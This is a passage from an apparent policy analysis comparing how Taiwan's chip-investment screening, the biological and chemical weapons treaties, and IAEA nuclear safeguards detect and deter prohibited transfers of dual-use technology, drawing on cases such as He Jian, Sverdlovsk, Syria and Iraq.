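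On March 29, 2002, Premier Yu Shyi-kun announced a compromise. Taiwanese firms could move three 8-inch plants to China by 2005, but a firm first had to reach volume production on 12-inch wafers in Taiwan. The Taiwan Solidarity Union, a party that opposed the opening, had asked for the same condition. The ministry then issued review guidelines. *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025) reports that these sent certain investments in strategic technology to a task force that could include the security agencies.

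The 12-inch condition was easy to check but required little of TSMC and UMC. Both were already making thousands of 12-inch wafers a month in Taiwan and had strong commercial reasons to expand. The condition wasn't deep, in the sense Downs and his co-authors use, so even perfect compliance would have been weak evidence that the government was managing the move.

### UMC and He Jian

The new system's hardest early test was He Jian Technology, a foundry in Suzhou, China, run by a former UMC manager. It was established on November 23, 2001, three months after the conference but four months before the ban ended. The fullest account is the *調查報告* (investigation report) issued in about 2011 by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that examines official misconduct. It sets out the prosecutors' case in detail and gives the courts' reasons for rejecting it.

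Prosecutors alleged that UMC's chairman, Robert Tsao, and its vice chairman, John Hsuan, had planned to use He Jian to enter China and counter SMIC. An outside investor would supply nearly $100 million through a chain of companies in the Virgin Islands, and UMC would supply used equipment, engineers and orders. Thirty-eight employees moved to He Jian in the first group, and more than 100 eventually followed. Recruits got 1.23 times their old pay and a promise of shares. He Jian's engineers could log in to a data system, which they nicknamed the "internet café", and download UMC's records of manufacturing faults and test results.

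According to prosecutors, He Jian had no research department of its own but was making 16,000 wafers a month by March 2004. It made a profit of about $55 million that year. TSMC, which had applied for permission, didn't open its Shanghai plant until late 2004.

Detection was slow. In April 2002 two newspapers reported He Jian's founding and UMC's plan to sell $255 million of old equipment to a middleman. UMC cancelled the sale two days later. The economics ministry fined He Jian's chairman in February 2004, and investigators opened a case in May, after noticing former UMC staff at the plant. They searched UMC's offices in February 2005, almost three years after the newspaper reports. The next month Tsao announced in a newspaper advertisement that UMC would accept 15% of He Jian in return for its "past assistance". The Taipei Times (2005) reported that the stake was worth more than $110 million.

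Regulators imposed three fines, and none had held up by the time of the Control Yuan's report.

| Date | Fined by | Party and reason | Fine | What happened on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Economics ministry | He Jian's chairman, for investing without permission | NT$2 million | The cabinet's appeals committee cancelled it in 2008 |
| April 2005 | Financial regulator | Tsao, for UMC's late and missing disclosures | NT$3 million | A court cancelled it in 2007, and the regulator lost its final appeal in 2009 |
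| February 2006 | Economics ministry | UMC, for investing without permission | NT$5 million | A court cancelled it in 2007, and the case was still before the top administrative court in about 2011 |

The NT$5 million fine on UMC, about $155,000, was 0.14% of the value of the stake and roughly one day of the profit that prosecutors attributed to He Jian in 2004. In April 2005 the maximum fine was NT$25 million, about $790,000, according to *UMC Chairman Fined, Investigations Continue* (2005), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy. Better detection alone could not have made the fines an effective deterrent, because even a company certain to be caught and fined the maximum would have paid less than 1% of what the stake was worth.

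The ministry also failed to prove its case against UMC. According to the Taipei Times (2007), the court that cancelled the fine held that the company had given He Jian technical assistance, which was not an investment. The law also required approval for technical cooperation, as the Taipei Times had reported when the ministry issued the fine. But the ministry's order treated UMC's help as the founding of a new company, so the ministry may have lost partly because it chose the wrong charge.

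The criminal case ended the same way. Prosecutors had charged Tsao, Hsuan and the head of a UMC affiliate with breach of trust and false accounting, and asked for prison terms of up to two years. A trial court acquitted all three in 2007, and the High Court upheld the verdict in 2008. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial of Tsao and Hsuan, partly because the lower courts had excluded evidence and refused to hear witnesses. Shen reports in *Former UMC execs found not guilty in Hejian case retrial* that the High Court acquitted both men again in 2010. The judges found no transfers of money between He Jian and either UMC or the two men, and prosecutors did not appeal. UMC later took over He Jian with official approval and now runs it as a subsidiary.

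The prosecutors did not prove their case, and the judges may have been right to reject it. The verdicts were still bad for deterrence, because either UMC had broken the law and the state could not prove it, or a company could lawfully lend its engineers to a Chinese start-up and later claim a share of the business.

The American Institute concluded in its cable that Taiwan's restrictions were failing to keep advanced technology out of China and were hurting the firms that obeyed them. *Controlling the Uncontrollable* (Chu 2008) draws on interviews to describe how chip companies broke the rules as they moved to China. Chu argued that this move created security problems for Taiwan and the United States, partly because chips have both civilian and military uses.

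The He Jian case is not evidence that permission works worse than a ban, because UMC's former staff set up the company while Taiwan still forbade chip plants in China, and enforcement came after the government had begun to allow them. Investigations were slow and fines were small in both periods.

### What approval could and could not control

The ministry relaxed the rules again in 2015, allowing up to three wholly owned 12-inch plants in China if their technology was at least one generation behind the company's best in Taiwan. The industry names each generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC won approval for a $3 billion plant in Nanjing, which opened in 2018 with a 16-nanometre process. By then TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

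TSMC's Nanjing plant is probably the best evidence for "effective management". The ministry knew who owned the plant, where it was and which process it would use. TSMC also had good reasons to obey, since it wanted to protect its best technology and needed the government's goodwill for its much larger business at home.

Approved projects could still involve lawbreaking. In 2016 the ministry's Investment Commission allowed UMC to develop memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese manufacturer. Lin Yi-ju (林薏茹), writing for a Taiwanese financial news site, reported that two engineers who had left the Taiwanese arm of the American company Micron brought its information to UMC and consulted it in their work. UMC said that it had forbidden this and that management hadn't known, but it admitted infringing one trade secret and agreed to pay the United States $60 million, almost 400 times the fine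 that Taiwan had tried to impose over He Jian. The Investment Commission had reviewed the partners and the technology, but it could not monitor what information the engineers used.

In 2022 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, bought a stake in Tsinghua Unigroup, a large Chinese chip company, without asking for approval. It bought the stake, worth about $800 million, through a fund controlled by its mainland subsidiary. Jiang reported in *iPhone maker Foxconn to pay US$330,000 in fines to Taiwan* that Foxconn blamed managers at the fund, denied avoiding approval on purpose and said it had reported the deal itself. The ministry fined it NT$10 million in January 2023, about 0.04% of the investment and, by Foxconn's calculation in the Taipei Times (2023), 0.00015% of its annual sales.

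Foxconn had nevertheless agreed to sell the stake a month before the fine. The fine can't explain that decision, so other pressure must have. Foxconn is a listed company with extensive business in Taiwan, and the government could make operating there difficult in other ways. This gave the government leverage similar to what a licence gives a regulator, but it would not work on a company without such ties.

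Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, got around controls on finished chips. American sanctions barred TSMC from supplying it. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC learned in October 2024 that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, and it stopped shipping to that customer. TSMC also suspended deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched a chip found on one of Huawei's AI processors. Sophgo said it had complied with all laws. According to Tyson's *Taiwan bans chip exports to Huawei, SMIC*, Huawei used shell companies to obtain two million chiplets, the small dies that manufacturers combine into a processor.

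This was diversion through an apparently lawful sale. TSMC had the customer's name, the chip design and a delivery address, but couldn't tell from these who would use the chips. Unlike a customs officer, though, it could see the design and could have asked why a little-known customer needed so many large AI chips.

### New penalties and a law without a start date

Since 2022 Taiwan's controls have focused more on people and technology. It raised the maximum sentence for economic espionage to 12 years in prison, which threatens individual engineers in a way that fines on companies did not. Analysts quoted by Pan and colleagues said the effect would depend on how strictly the government applied the law. In late 2023 Taiwan published a list of more than 20 core technologies to keep from China, including methods for making sub-14-nanometre chips.

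Taiwanese authorities have been more active in recent cases than in the He Jian years. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for poaching engineers. It alleged that SMIC had used a company in Samoa to open a disguised office in Taiwan, much as Taiwanese investors had once used the Virgin Islands to enter China. That August, prosecutors charged three people under the National Security Act over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The alleged beneficiary was a Japanese equipment supplier, so the case provides little evidence about leaks to China.

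In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers of strategic goods. The listing requires an export permit for each sale, though news reports called it a ban. Taiwan acted six years after the United States restricted Huawei in 2019, and after the shell-company orders had come to light.

A wider reform has moved slowly. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act. Under the new Article 22, companies need approval for certain investments abroad, depending on the country, industry, technology and amount. Lee explains that officials may refuse an application, or attach conditions, if the investment would harm Taiwan's national interests or economy, or conflict with its treaties. They may also refuse a company with a serious unresolved labour dispute. The amended act penalises companies that invest without approval.

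The amendments became law on May 7, 2025, but the Ministry of Economic Affairs text lets the cabinet decide when Article 22 takes effect. The cabinet had not set a date when the law publisher Chambers issued *Investing In... 2026* (2026). The approval rule for investment in China doesn't depend on that date, because it comes from an older law on relations across the Taiwan Strait. *Taiwan firms face tighter China investment scrutiny after new law* (Chuang, 2026) reports that officials have been applying the approval rule more strictly since July 2026, when China began enforcing a law on ethnic unity that they fear could be applied to Taiwanese people abroad.

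Article 22 matters more for investment outside China, which is growing fast. Taiwan approved three times as much investment abroad in the first seven months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, largely because of TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%* (2026).

Taiwan's government once required chip plants abroad to be at least two generations behind those at home, but the ministry then said TSMC could invest in 2-nanometre production in the United States. In late 2025 officials proposed bringing the two-generation gap back. In 2026 the ministry approved a 3-nanometre plant in Japan, only one generation behind TSMC's newest process. But the plant won't open until 2028, when TSMC expects to have a newer process at home. Whether a plant meets a two-generation rule can therefore depend on whether officials measure the gap when they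 approve the plant or when it opens.

### TSMC's lead over SMIC

If Taiwan's limits protected its technology, the effect should be visible in TSMC's lead over SMIC. The table gives the approximate years when each company began volume production. SMIC never announced its 7-nanometre process, so the date for that process comes from analysts who took apart devices containing the chips.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Gap | Taiwan's rule when SMIC got there |
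|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 micron (180 nm) | 1999 | 2002 | 3 years | Chip ban just ending |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years | A few 8-inch plants allowed |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | 12-inch plants newly allowed |
| 14 or 16 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years | 12-inch plants allowed, one generation behind |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 or 2023 | 4 to 5 years | Heavier penalties for espionage |

The years are approximate, and the gap in output was often wider because SMIC at first made only small numbers of chips at each new generation. Even so, the lead doesn't seem to have shrunk as Taiwan eased its limits. It was shortest in the mid-2000s, soon after the first easing, and longer after the larger easing of 2015. In 2002 the government said it wanted a lead of at least five years, but by this measure the lead was rarely that long.

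Taiwan's rules are only one explanation for this pattern, and probably not the main one. TSMC spent far more on research than SMIC, and its large customers paid for each new generation. Foreign controls on equipment also mattered more over time. American restrictions in the early 2000s did not stop SMIC from reaching 90 nanometres. After 2019, the Dutch government blocked sales to China of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, and from 2020 the United States restricted SMIC's access to other advanced tools. SMIC had to make 7-nanometre chips with older machines, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips.

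Taiwanese engineers helped keep the gap from growing further. Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at TSMC, joined SMIC in 2017 after several years at Samsung in South Korea and led its work on 14- and 7-nanometre chips. Limits on Taiwanese investment in China could not have stopped him from joining SMIC.

Chiang and Muggah recommend Taiwan's screening as an example for the United States, but the record only partly supports them. Screening worked reasonably well for TSMC in Nanjing, where a large company had asked for permission and wanted to protect the same secrets as the officials. He Jian did not ask for permission, and neither the old ban nor the new permission system stopped it. Taiwan never tried a well-enforced ban, so we can't tell whether one would have worked better. The limits seem to have been weakest at stopping people from taking their knowledge to China, which Taiwan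 left largely unrestricted until 2022.

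## Biological and chemical weapons: two bans, one with inspectors

Comparing two arms treaties gives a better idea of what inspectors add to a ban than Taiwan's record does. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each ban a whole class of weapon, but only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate. Before them, governments had only the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned using either kind of weapon in war but let countries keep making both.

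### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment for spreading them. Research on vaccines and defence remains lawful. Because the treaty sets no numerical limits, a flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on how its owner intends to use it.

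A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, one of which was the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. Treaty members later agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, but many file none, and nobody is responsible for checking the reports.

Negotiators accepted these terms partly because the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors and partly because Western governments thought they were giving up little. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large programme of its own, hoping that genetic engineering would produce bacteria and viruses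 more useful to its army than natural strains.

Much of this work went on inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and drugs. *The Soviet biological weapons program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, puts the whole programme's workforce at up to 65,000 between 1928 and 1992, which may be a total for the period rather than the number in any one year.

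In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. The United States raised the outbreak as a possible breach of the treaty in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The question stayed open until 1992, when the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city. The team plotted where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. It estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

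By then insiders had exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work on plague and other diseases. The British and American governments privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied the allegations. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That same year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States, where he gave a much fuller account of the programme.

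Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to exchange visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s before Western experts had seen the main military laboratories. Gorbachev had tried to end the programme, but Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn conclude in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

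These revelations encouraged governments to try to add inspections to the treaty. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by early 2001 the chairman had produced a full draft. Members would have had to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, and to accept occasional visits. A new organisation would also have investigated suspected breaches.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats, because lawful and unlawful work use the same equipment, and that visits would expose defence secrets and drug companies' confidential information. Supporters largely conceded that visits could not prove a laboratory innocent, but argued that having to declare sites and receive visitors would make cheating harder to hide. The two sides disagreed about whether weak inspections would add to what intelligence agencies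 already knew or give other governments a false sense of security. Because the protocol never came into force, neither forecast has been tested.

Governments returned to the subject two decades later. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, describes the August session of a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. Compliance and verification is one of seven subjects on the group's agenda. Delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed widely about transfer controls. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse exports. The group had five negotiating days left. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), in The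 Brussels Times, reports that when the group met again in December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded it that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance.

### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but permits industry to use chemicals under monitoring. The ban depends on purpose. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student guide by the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it.

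A recent case shows how broad this is. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin that is not on the treaty's lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, still treats any use of it to kill as use of a chemical weapon, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

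A ban on purposes is hard to inspect, so the treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A country that joins has 30 days to declare any weapons, weapons plants and relevant industrial sites. It must destroy the weapons and destroy or convert the plants while inspectors watch. It also sends the OPCW yearly figures on what its industry made, used and traded.

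| Group | Examples | What is lawful | Sites inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agent, ricin | Research, medicine and defence, up to one tonne per country | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard agent | Commercial use, with declarations above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both common in industry | Commercial use, with declarations above 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
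| Other chemical plants | Makers of many ordinary organic chemicals | Commercial use, with declarations above 30 or 200 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 130 |

For a routine inspection, the OPCW picks a declared site whose output is large enough to qualify. It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 or other plant. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples at some sites. A Schedule 2 inspection may last up to four days, but the others normally last no more than one day.

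Routine inspections cover only what a country has declared. The treaty also lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site was declared. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can block the request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused country has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. But it can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, cover sensitive equipment, and limit which rooms they enter.

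This makes the treaty both stricter and more permissive than its biological counterpart. It bans possession of chemical weapons for any purpose, but lets a factory make thousands of tonnes of phosgene if it reports the amount and admits inspectors. Nuclear inspections similarly combine permission with accounting.

### Tonnage, money and inspectors

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts the convention among the most successful disarmament treaties. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every weapon in their declared stockpiles, 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent according to WFUNA. The United States finished last, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The tonnage excludes weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Japan had destroyed about 149,000 of the 174,000 declared items by January 2026.

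Most of this tonnage belonged to Russia and the United States, which had agreed in 1990 to stop production and cut their stocks. The chemical treaty didn't cause that decision, but it allowed each country to watch the other destroy its weapons, an assurance the biological treaty didn't provide.

The cost is small for a worldwide regime. OPCW members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). It provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. About 5,000 industrial sites are subject to inspection, so at 200 inspections a year the average site would wait 25 years. The OPCW inspects the plants that matter most, those in Schedules 1 and 2, far more often.

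Even this modest programme has been hard to maintain. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and India (2025) urged it to return to that number. Thirty-two members were behind on their contributions when the budget passed. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general warned that travel costs and worsening security might stop it from completing the year's inspections.

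### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. A month earlier, a suspected chemical attack had hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States estimated that it killed more than 1,000 people, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Foreign ships took the most dangerous chemicals out of the country in 2014, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared.

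OPCW experts doubted the declaration almost from the start. From 2014 they compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and identified 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of nerve agent or munitions. Only seven had been settled by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Meanwhile the attacks continued. OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces had used sarin in March 2017 and chlorine on several other occasions. In January 2026 they reported on a 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita, in which a helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder, injuring 35 people. Chlorine is a particular problem for inspectors because it is not on any of the treaty's schedules. Waterworks and factories everywhere use it, so the treaty bans its use as a weapon but does not track it as it tracks phosgene.

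Detection therefore worked much better than punishment. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the 2017 sarin attacks. Syria did neither, and the following April OPCW members suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never used before. The suspension mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Russia had used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The heavier penalties came from outside the treaty, when the United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018.

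Assad fell in December 2024, after what the OPCW's head called "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(c)*, 2025). The new government let inspectors back in and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have been part of the programme. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs in August, and the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that her staff had verified this, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

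Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, chemists from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed a visit, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on December 24 and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The government opened an investigation.

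The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026 (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). As late as May, Syria had completed none of the measures that members had required in 2021 before they would restore those rights. The decision was probably sensible, since the offending government no longer existed and the OPCW needed its successor's help. But it meant that members waived their condition the first time they had to apply it.

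For 11 years, inspectors could show that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not find what was missing. They still removed most of a large arsenal from a country at war. Nothing comparable has happened under the biological treaty.

### The Novichok attacks and the unused challenge inspection

In September 2017 the OPCW verified that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that summer after her partner, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and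 Russia denied any involvement.

Russia had never declared any Novichoks, although Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, had revealed their existence in 1992. They were not on the schedules, but their use in Salisbury was still illegal because of the general ban on poisoning people. OPCW laboratories confirmed what the substance was, and members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 with effect from 2020. Routine inspection could hardly have prevented the attack, because a small laboratory can make enough poison for an assassination and no government would declare a laboratory used for that.

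A challenge inspection is meant for such a place, but Britain did not request one, and no member ever has. OPCW members have repeatedly told the organisation to be ready for one (OPCW, 2025). An accuser has good reasons to hold back. It may have to reveal how it knows where to look, and the accused has several days to clean up. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. It can also demand an inspection in return.

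No member has requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years, so a government planning to cheat would probably put the chance of one close to zero, which lowers the penalty it expects. Some defenders of the treaty argue that the possibility of a challenge inspection deters cheating, but that hope was more reasonable in 1997 than it is now. The OPCW also cannot start a challenge inspection by itself. When it received allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, the director-general told members that his staff had no authority to act without a substantiated request from a member.

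### Why the two treaties are hard to compare

The two treaties' different results may reflect differences between the weapons as well as the presence of inspectors. Chemical weapons act within minutes or hours, and armies used them in large quantities in the First World War and in the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. Germs take days to make people ill, sunlight and wind make their effects unpredictable, and a contagious disease can spread back to the attacker's own side. Generals' doubts about biological weapons may therefore explain the rarity of attacks as much as the treaty does.

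Biological weapons are also easier to hide than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a battle, and making it takes ingredients that suppliers can track and equipment that resists corrosion. Bacteria multiply, so a government can keep a small culture in a freezer and grow more when needed. It can grow them in the same fermenters that make vaccines, then sterilise the equipment before any inspection.

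After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than the OPCW has ever had, including the right to enter almost any site without notice. They still needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons, and the full extent of the programme emerged only after a senior official defected in 1995. An inspectorate like the OPCW's would probably have had even more trouble uncovering the Soviet programme. American negotiators were right in 2001 that inspections would be difficult, but that doesn't mean they would have been worthless. The inspectors in Iraq knew something was wrong because officials had to keep changing their story under persistent questioning.

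Large chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped design its inspections. But drug companies opposed much of the biological protocol, because visitors might learn valuable secrets, such as how a company grew a particular organism.

### Stigma or cover for cheats

Defenders of the Biological Weapons Convention say it did good without inspectors by making these weapons shameful. Guterres told the working group in December 2026 that the treaty had helped to prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years. He was asking governments to strengthen it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But no country now claims a right to biological weapons, and no battlefield use has been confirmed since 1975. Governments that wanted the weapons hid them, which raised the cost and made it harder to train troops to use them.

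Stigma may also encourage insiders to talk. Pasechnik said he had come to find his work abhorrent. When a weapon is illegal, a scientist who reveals it can see himself as upholding a promise his government made, not simply as a traitor. Here, the tips that matter in Acemoglu and Jackson's model came from the people doing the forbidden work.

Critics reply that the treaty protected the Soviet Union. Soviet diplomats could point to their government's signature while Biopreparat expanded, and Western governments had no right to enter Soviet sites and check. This is a strong argument about the Soviet Union, but it is weaker as a claim that the treaty disadvantaged the West. Nixon had given up American biological weapons more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, so the United States would probably have had none even without it. The treaty did not reassure the Soviet side either.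 Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The treaty probably had its greatest effect on countries with a mild interest in these weapons, because the embarrassment of being caught outweighed a doubtful military benefit. In the terms that Downs and his co-authors use, the treaty was shallow for these countries and for the United States, but deep for the Soviet Union, which ignored it. Keeping mildly interested countries from pursuing the weapons is less reassuring if one determined government can cause a disaster alone, as the Soviet programme might have done.

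Stigma also depends on other governments acting on it. Using poison gas had been illegal since 1925 and was widely abhorred, but Iraq still gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. Most governments did little, and Iraq continued. After the Ghouta attack, by contrast, the threat of air strikes brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, and inspectors then supervised the removal of its declared weapons.

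## Nuclear safeguards: civilian use allowed under inspection

A lawful nuclear plant can make the material for the core of a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have a harder job than the chemical inspectors. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The centrifuges that enrich it to about 4% for a power station can also enrich it to the level weapon designers want, about 90%. Uranium-fuelled reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel.

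### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament, and the other members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, including enriching uranium and separating plutonium under inspection.

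*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a 1968 US State Department paper which concluded that the countries with the most developed civilian nuclear programmes would be the closest to a bomb. West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but it accepted inspection partly because inspectors could also convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a weapon.

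Exporting countries strengthened the bargain by restricting what they sell. Since the 1970s, two groups of them have published lists of nuclear goods that members should export to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, so a government that refuses inspection loses its lawful suppliers.

The IAEA applied safeguards in about 190 countries in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but the terms varied. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspection only of particular items. The five nuclear-weapon states offer a list of plants, and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect.

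### Accounts, seals and cameras

Safeguards start with accounting for nuclear material. A country declares its material and the design of its plants, and inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's records and the material itself. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, they add what came in to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and what remains. The result, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero because no instrument is perfect. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could show a discrepancy of 80 kg even if none was stolen.

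That error would be ten times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20%). These figures allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled bomb maker might need less than the IAEA assumes.

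Inspectors can't tell from accounts alone whether material is missing, so they also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records movements between visits. Operators can try to fool inspectors by filling a rack with dummy fuel or by borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

The IAEA decides how often to inspect each material by estimating how quickly a government could turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The detection goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

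| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal | Implied visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as oxide | 1 month | 12 |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | 4 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | 1 |

Suppose a country stores 100 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium as oxide. Four cans hold one significant quantity. The one-month goal applies, so inspectors must visit 12 times a year. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, four visits a year would be enough.

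The number of cans inspectors measure on a visit depends on how sure they want to be. If someone has replaced four cans with dummies, inspectors must measure 44 cans at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. For a 20% chance, they need to measure only six. The 2001 glossary gives 90% and 20% as the agency's "high" and "low" detection levels.

For the most dangerous materials, the inspectors' target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time needed to make the material into weapon parts. A government that emptied the storage cans the day after an inspection might finish the parts before the inspectors returned, provided it had already built and tested the rest of the weapon. Cameras that send pictures to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna can shorten the delay in detection, if the government allows them.

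### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq had accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel while scientists in other buildings there worked on a secret enrichment programme. Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, but in practice inspectors visited only the sites where Iraq had declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel. The Gulf War interrupted that effort, and inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council then uncovered the wider programme.

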